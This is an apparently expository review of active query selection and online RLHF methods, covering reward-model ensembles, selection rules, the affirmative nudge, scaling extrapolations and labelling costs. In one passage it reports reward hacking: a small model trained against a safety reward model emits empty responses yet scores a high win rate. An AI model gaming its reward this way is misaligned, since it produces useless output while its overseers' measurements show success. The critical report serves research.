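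The method also keeps the language model fixed. The researchers train an ensemble of small networks on top of it, each with a few million parameters. They score a pair by the mutual information between the person's answer and the choice of network, plus a bonus for prompts unlike those already selected. After adding a pair to the batch, they update the bonus but not the mutual information. This keeps the batch from filling with near copies, and they don't have to retrain the networks until all the labels arrive.

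An earlier study by Gleave and Irving found no benefit over random selection. According to Melo and colleagues, that study selected queries by mutual information alone and fine-tuned whole language models for its ensemble. They attribute its result to poor uncertainty estimates and redundant queries within each batch. The savings of 33% and 68% therefore depend on how the batch is built. They refer to how well the reward model predicts preferences, not to how well an agent trained with it would perform.

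### Asking only while the winner is in doubt

A reward model can be uncertain about the size of a score gap and still be sure which response is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design and similar methods waste labels on such pairs. Their greedy rule computes a confidence interval for every gap and selects the pair with the largest value of

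margin of error − |estimated gap|

This is how much the interval must still shrink before it excludes zero. Three invented pairs show how the choice differs from other rules.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Confidence interval | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 to 5.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 to 0.70 | **0.30** |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

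A rule that picks the widest interval would select pair 1, although its winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling would select pair 3, whose gap is closest to zero. The greedy rule selects pair 2.

Zhao and Jun prove that the widest-interval rule can need far more labels than the greedy rule. Suppose there are d pairs, each testing a separate feature, and all the gaps are 1 except one, which is ε. The widest-interval rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs on the order of d/ε² labels to identify every winner. The greedy rule stops selecting the easy pairs and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

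A second algorithm has a guarantee for any set of pairs that depends on how hard the particular problem is. The main part of its label requirement is proportional to

difficulty = the largest value of xᵀH⁻¹x / gap² among all pairs

where H is the average Fisher information per label, under the division of labels between pairs that makes this value smallest. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, so they were the same for easy and hard problems. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for all algorithms. If no true gap exceeds 4, the lower bound contains at least 0.14 times the same difficulty, so the two agree to within a factor of about seven, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

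This algorithm needs few rounds because it halves its target error each time. With a smallest gap of 0.01, it needs about nine main rounds and a warm-up batch. It then repeats every query from the main rounds in one final batch, because its confidence formula is valid only if the choice of pairs didn't depend on the answers used in the fit. This repetition doubles the number of labels needed for the main part of the procedure.

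The goal of identifying every winner is also stricter than most developers need. An agent loses almost nothing if the reward model misorders two responses with a gap of 0.01, but ordering them correctly could take most of the labels. Zhao and Jun do not establish how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

One experiment tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's human-labelled data, with a linear layer on a fixed 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Each of its 50 runs collected labels in batches of 50. The reward model predicted held-out preferences better with the greedy rule than with random selection or four other methods. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up with the greedy rule.

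The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They scored the choices with two larger reward models, and the greedy rule scored higher on average than all five alternatives under both. Its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero. Together with Shen and colleagues' results, this is decent evidence that using x as well as p leads to better queries, but it doesn't settle which formula is best.

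### Compressed gradients from the language model

The best features for choosing queries may depend on which language model the developer wants to train. For *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Gemma 2B on different sets of examples, then trained both on each of three sets of preferences. One of the preference sets gave one version its highest win rate and the other its lowest.

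Their method therefore takes its features from the model being trained. It uses DPO, which treats β · log(π/ρ), the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, as the reward. The gradient of this reward lists how the reward would change with each parameter. The difference between two responses' gradients replaces x, and the method selects pairs whose differences are unlike those of earlier pairs. The formula has no factor p(1 − p), so it doesn't favour pairs in which either response is about equally likely to be preferred.

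Full gradients would be impractically large, so Lin and colleagues use LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the original parameters. This reduces the gradient to 1–2% of the model's size, which is still 70 to 140 million numbers per response for a model with 7 billion parameters. They then compress these to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the relations between gradients. Results were worse with fewer numbers and did not improve with more.

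In each round, the current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. The method selects 50 pairs, updating its information matrix after each choice so it can avoid repetition within a batch. It then trains the language model on the 50 labelled pairs for four passes. Choosing the pairs requires gradients for 3,000 responses, while training on 100 responses four times requires only 400 gradients. Selection therefore takes more computation than training, and the developers have to repeat it every round because the model has changed.

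On summaries and long answers, models trained this way got higher average rewards than those trained with the alternatives. One alternative, a rule that uses predicted score gaps, did worse than random selection on Llama 2 7B. Lin and colleagues expect all selection methods to perform similarly on very noisy data and say the differences also tend to shrink with larger models. On summaries with Llama 2, their method was doing about as well as the others by the end.

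A reward model both supplied the labels and judged the final responses, so the results don't show whether people would notice the improvement. The comparison with one rival method, APO, was also uneven because APO didn't get new responses from the updated models.

### Updating 200 numbers after every label

Updating a reward model can be slow even when only its small final layer is refitted. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of tracking a reward model's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks. The slowest used Markov chain Monte Carlo on the final layer, which draws many possible sets of weights for that layer and needed a thousand or more steps after every label.

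Their own method allows all the layers to change, but only in 200 directions. It writes the network's parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Az

where θ₀ is a starting point, A is a fixed matrix and z is a list of 200 numbers. To find useful directions, the researchers first train the network briefly on a few labels and record how its parameters move. Random directions also work if there are enough of them.

An extended Kalman filter, a method engineers often use to track moving objects, then keeps a best estimate of z and a 200 × 200 table of its uncertainty. This table has 40,000 entries, whereas a network of 5,000 parameters would need 25 million without the reduction. After each label, the filter shifts the estimate in proportion to its prediction error and reduces the uncertainty in the direction the query tested. It uses only the newest label, so it processes 60 labels over 60 rounds. The other methods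 went through all the earlier labels again each round to avoid forgetting them, for a total of 1,830.

The method was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and more than 40 times as fast as the last-layer sampling method. With 60 labels per task, it predicted preferences at least as well, on average, as the alternatives. The reward networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of language models.

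Active selection was not reliably better than random selection in these tests. Mutual information was the only selection rule with which all five methods did at least as well as with random queries. The final agents performed about equally well whichever active method had produced their reward model, so the better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour. None of the methods predicted crowdsourced labels well, which the researchers attribute to differences in what the labellers wanted.

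### What a fixed network can't learn

Shen and colleagues, Melo and colleagues, and Zhao and Jun never retrained the agent, so their results measure the gain from better queries but not the gain from labels on new behaviour. Zhou and Biyik trained agents only after the labelling had ended, on recorded behaviour. *ActiveDPO* updates the agent every round, but so did most of the methods it was compared with, so that comparison also mainly measures the gain from better queries. Asghari and colleagues combine an ensemble of small networks with regular updates to the agent.

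Freezing the network also limits what the reward model can learn. Suppose its representation captures the tone and subject of a legal answer but not whether the cited cases exist. Two answers that differ only in an invented citation then have almost the same representation, so x is close to zero. The small model will give them nearly equal rewards, however many labels it is trained on. An information-based rule would make this worse, because it would score such a pair near zero and never select it for labeling. Random selection would include some of these pairs.

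Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs informative representations. They suspect that it works because language models already represent quality in a nearly linear way, and they ask whether the best representations for judging responses differ from the best ones for writing them. Developers can test whether the representations are missing features by labelling some random pairs and comparing the small model's accuracy with that of a fully retrained reward model. A full refit costs about $4.50, so they could afford to run this test every few hundred labels.

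## Updating a language model after every 64 labels

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind also use an ensemble of small networks to choose queries, but they keep training the large networks as the labels arrive. They update both the reward model and the agent after every 64 labels and never restart either. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the agent did as well as one trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. A model supplied all the labels, so the study doesn't show how much human labelling the method would save.

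### Four schedules on one pipeline

All four methods in the study trained a Gemma language model with about nine billion parameters. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, another Google model, supplied the labels in place of humans. The researchers measured each agent's win rate, the share of comparisons in which its responses beat those of a baseline model.

Offline RLHF collects all the labels first and trains once. Periodic RLHF retrains the reward model and the agent from scratch after every 25,600 labels (400 batches of 64). Online RLHF makes an incremental update to both after every batch of 64. Information-directed exploration does the same, but chooses the response pairs whose outcome is most uncertain.

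Retraining more often improves the periodic method's results but quickly becomes expensive, as the table shows for 200,000 labels. The last column uses the earlier estimate of $200 for training an agent with 8 billion parameters.

| Labels between trainings | Trainings | Labels processed by the reward model | Cost of the agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 | $200 |
| 25,600 | 8 | 916,800 | $1,600 |
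| 64 | 3,125 | 313 million | $625,000 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 20 billion | $40 million |

Online RLHF also makes 3,125 updates for 200,000 labels, but each update adds only 64 labels to what the reward model has already learned.

### What happens in one batch

With uncertainty-guided queries, each batch has five steps:

1. The agent writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The selection rule picks one pair of responses for each prompt, and the simulated labeller chooses between them.
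3. The algorithm adjusts the reward model using the 64 labels.
4. It adjusts the agent using the new reward model's scores.
5. The agent writes 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts, which need no labels, and the algorithm adjusts the agent again.

In the last step, the reward model ranks the 16 responses to each prompt. The algorithm pairs the best with the worst and the second-best with the second-worst, and uses each pair in both orders. One order mainly makes the better response more likely, and the other makes the worse response less likely.

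The algorithm also limits how far the agent can move from an anchor, an earlier version of itself. The usual penalty keeps the starting model as the anchor, but here the anchor follows the agent. Suppose the agent moves one unit per update and the anchor then covers a tenth of the distance between them. The anchor ends up nine units behind, whether the agent has moved 100 units or 1,000. A moving anchor therefore limits how fast the agent moves but not how far it can move in total.

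That suits frequent labelling, since each new batch of labels covers the agent's latest behaviour as long as the behaviour doesn't change too much between batches.

### The affirmative nudge

Performance in RLHF often rises for a while and then collapses, which Asghari and colleagues call tanking. They prevent it by adding a small positive number, called an "affirmative nudge", to every signal that determines how much the algorithm raises or lowers a response's probability.

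In a simplified version, a response's signal is its predicted chance of beating the other response, minus one half. If the better response has an 80% chance, the two signals are +0.30 and −0.30. Adding a nudge of 0.05 to both changes them to +0.35 and −0.25. The algorithm still favours the better response, but it now pushes that response up more strongly than it pushes the other down.

Whether an update raises or lowers a response's probability matters because a language model's probabilities always add up to 1. If training makes one response less likely, others must become more likely, and these can include nonsense that the reward model has never scored. Raising the probability of a response that the agent has just generated is safer, since the reward model has at least scored that response.

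Work on a different algorithm fits this explanation. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studies training on responses from an outdated version of the agent with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Training collapsed after the algorithm pushed the probabilities of low-scoring responses too low. Asghari and colleagues train on fresh responses, so tanking may have a different cause in their setting.

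The explanation is also incomplete. If the algorithm trained on responses drawn at random from the current agent, adding a constant to every signal would not change the average update, because the upward pushes on different responses would cancel out. The nudge can still affect individual updates, and here the algorithm picks responses by their scores, so the pushes may not cancel. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how large the nudge's benefit is and where it comes from.

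### A hundred opinions on each response

The reward model's large network has one head that produces the main score and 100 small heads used to measure uncertainty. Each small head combines a network with fixed random parameters and a larger one that learns from the labels.

The fixed networks keep the heads' predictions different until there are labels to learn from, so the heads disagree mainly where labels are missing. Suppose no label has covered a certain kind of pair. One head's fixed network gives a score gap of +2, another's gives −1, and their trainable networks still add nothing, so the heads disagree. If labels then show that the true gap is +1, the first head's trainable network learns to add −1, the second's learns to add +2, and both heads predict +1.

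Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. The selection rule picks the pair for which the heads' predictions have the highest variance, as Christiano and colleagues' rule did for video clips. In one of the study's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The heads disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the second pair gives information about which answer is right, but the responses in the first pair differ only in wording.

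The heads increase the reward model's size by well under 5%, and the large network needs to process each response only once for all of them. Training the heads on a new batch leaves the large network fixed, but updating the main score changes it. The algorithm therefore can't reuse stored representations from batch to batch, unlike methods that keep the network permanently fixed.

Some of the same researchers had already used this kind of uncertainty estimate to select queries in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). Their best method needed far fewer queries than one that just took pairs of responses from the language model. In that study, they learned a reward model and used it to pick the best of several responses. The 2026 study adds continuous training of the agent.

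### Two causes of a tenfold saving

The tenfold saving comes from both continuous updating and better queries. In Asghari and colleagues' graph of win rates, all three alternatives do much better than offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration does best. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, an independent review, notes that periodic RLHF and plain online RLHF help but don't match information-directed exploration.

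The rest isn't necessarily due to query selection, because the method with uncertainty-guided queries also has a different main head. The other methods calculate the score with a single linear layer, while this one uses a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. A more flexible head might learn more from the same labels, even if the queries were chosen at random. Separating the two effects would require testing the larger head with plain online RLHF.

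The periodic method is also a weak test of whether a few rounds would be enough. It does not use any of its own labels until it first retrains, after 25,600 labels. By then, the best method has passed the 20,000 labels of the headline result and made more than 300 updates. A periodic method with four rounds of 5,000 labels would be a more useful comparison, and would need four agent runs instead of 313 updates. It might achieve much of the saving, since early rounds helped most in the length example.

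### From tenfold to a thousandfold

The study's largest claim is that one million labels collected online would be worth a billion collected offline. Asghari and colleagues present this as an extrapolation. They fitted each method's win rate to the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels. The parameter a is the number of labels at which the curve reaches 50%, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many labels halve the loss rate.

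The saving grows with the number of labels because b differs between the two methods. The saving rises from tenfold at 20,000 online labels to a thousandfold at one million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the online method as for the offline one. A modest change in that ratio changes the forecast a lot.

| Online b divided by offline b | Offline labels that match one million online labels | Gain |
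|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1.8 | 229 million | 229 |
| 2.0 | 500 million | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1 billion | about 1,000 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 billion | 2,400 |

A thousandfold saving in labels can also correspond to an ordinary difference in quality. Suppose the online method reaches a win rate of 75% with 20,000 labels, the offline method reaches the same rate with 200,000, and the online method's b is 0.3. With a million labels each, the curves give 92% for the online method and 80% for the offline one. The offline curve rises so slowly that the offline method would need a billion labels to reach 92%.

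A billion labels is 5,000 times the 200,000 in the main comparison, and there is no data on whether the curve still holds there. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. If people disagree about some pairs however good the agent is, real win rates will level off below 100%. If the offline method levels off at a lower rate than the online one, no number of offline labels could reach the online rate, and a ratio of labels would no longer make sense. The Weekly Salt accepts the saving in labels within the simulation but is cautious about the thousandfold figure for similar reasons.

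### A simulated labeller and a single judge

The simulated labeller has one set of preferences, answers immediately and never gets careless. The study therefore doesn't test one of Ziegler and colleagues' main objections to continuous labelling, that bad labels can reach the reward model before anyone notices them.

The task may also be easier because the simulated labeller is itself a reward model, so its preferences come from scores, as do those of the model being trained. Human preferences can depend on the particular pair or form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores could reproduce such preferences exactly.

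The evaluation depends on the same simulation, so an agent could learn habits that the simulated labeller likes and people don't, and the win rate would count them as improvements. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from training a small Gemma model to score well on a safety reward model. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate according to that reward model was above 70%. Asghari and colleagues print coherent responses from their agent, so nothing that extreme happened, but a milder loss of ability might not show up in the win rate.

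In one printed example, the agents were asked how far a person had walked. The offline agent made an algebra mistake, got 33.33 km and said that none of the four options was correct. The agent trained with uncertainty-guided queries found the right answer, 50 km. The researchers chose simple, extreme examples, so this one doesn't show how often the agents differ this much.

The study used only one agent of one size. It doesn't report the total computation, and it withholds some details of the method, which makes exact replication difficult.

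### Other tests of uncertain queries

Later work on choosing queries during continuous training has produced mixed results. Oh and colleagues compared random pairs with an active method in online DPO, which applies DPO to labels on the agent's latest responses. The active method first picked the prompts on which the agent's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, it did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs.

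With GPT-5-mini as the judge of harmlessness, random pairs did clearly better than the active method on one model, with a win rate of 85% compared with 66%. The active method prevented some collapses in general ability, especially on the small Gemma model. But each of its cycles of choosing queries and training took 181 seconds, compared with nine for random pairs.

This isn't a direct test of the 100-head ensemble, because a large gap in implied reward often means that the winner is already clear, while Asghari and colleagues look for pairs on which the heads disagree. Other selection rules have done better. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, two of them reached their best results with far fewer labelled pairs than the other methods under three training objectives. Random selection also did well under two of those objectives, though only with large datasets.

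*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses an ensemble to decide which prompts need an outside label, an extension that Asghari and colleagues leave for future work. The agent writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each of the ensemble's 20 heads votes for the best one. If the votes are widely split, the algorithm requests a label from an outside reward model. If the heads mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair of responses itself. The ensemble's labels train only the agent, so the ensemble is never trained on its own mistakes.

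The researchers counted responses and computation as well as labels. The table gives totals for three runs with a model of about one billion parameters. SEA is an earlier method that uses the same kind of ensemble.

| Method | Responses generated | Labels requested | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 384,000 | 192,000 | about 67 |
| SEA | 3,840,000 | 135,900 | about 170 |
| AERO | 3,840,000 | 81,800 | about 160 |

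AERO used 57% fewer labels than online DPO and reached higher win rates according to the reward model that supplied the labels. Online DPO also updates the agent continuously, so this saving comes on top of the gain from frequent updates. Part of the saving came from how AERO chose which prompts to label, since choosing the same share of prompts at random gave worse results at every label budget the researchers compared.

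The evidence is weaker when outside judges compare the responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge is a version of GPT-4, AERO had a clear lead with one small model but not with the other. In a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model, AERO matched SEA and beat online DPO, but the methods' results on another test, Arena-Hard, were not clearly different. The ensemble's labels also disagreed with the outside reward model 24% of the time.

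A developer can also build exploration into the agent's training objective instead of into the choice of pairs. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a bonus that steers the agent towards responses whose value is uncertain but may be high.

### The cost of 32 responses per label

Asghari and colleagues' best method generates 32 responses for every label, 16 to find a pair worth labelling and 16 for the extra training step. That is 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. The offline method needs at least 400,000 responses to collect 200,000 labels, because each label compares two responses, and it then generates more to train the agent. The online method may therefore generate no more text in total, despite generating far more per label.

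We can roughly estimate the missing computation cost from Singhal and colleagues' figures. AERO needed about 0.15 GPU-seconds per response, including training. If a model nine times as large takes nine times as long, 32 responses take about 43 GPU-seconds. At $3 per GPU-hour, that adds 3.6 cents to each label, or $720 for 20,000 labels. The hardware and training steps differ, so the true cost could easily be several times higher or lower.

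Avoiding 180,000 ordinary human labels at $1.30 each would save $234,000, so an error of that size wouldn't matter. With AI labels at one cent each, it would save $1,800, and the extra computation could use up much of that. AERO used 110,200 fewer labels than online DPO but 93 more GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the extra computation pays off if a label costs more than about a quarter of a cent for the small model, or 2.3 cents for one nine times as large.

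In the earlier examples, every round added the same cost, F, however few labels it collected. With incremental updates, most of the computation grows with the number of labels, so using smaller batches adds little computation. Each extra round mainly adds waiting time.

The simulation leaves out the time each batch takes. Collecting 20,000 labels takes 313 batches, so a crowdsourcing project that needed two days per batch would take 626 days. If 64 people were online together and each took two minutes per comparison, close to the time in OpenAI's summarisation project, the labelling itself would take about ten and a half hours. However, they would also have to wait almost six minutes after every batch for the estimated computation on eight GPUs.

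Paying all 64 people while they wait would cost the same as about 185 labels per batch, or 58,000 over the whole project. This would bring the online method's total cost to the equivalent of 78,000 labels, so its saving over 200,000 labels would fall from tenfold to about 2.6-fold. More GPUs would shorten the wait. The developers could also let people label the next batch while the models update, as Christiano and colleagues did, but the queries would then come from an agent one batch out of date.
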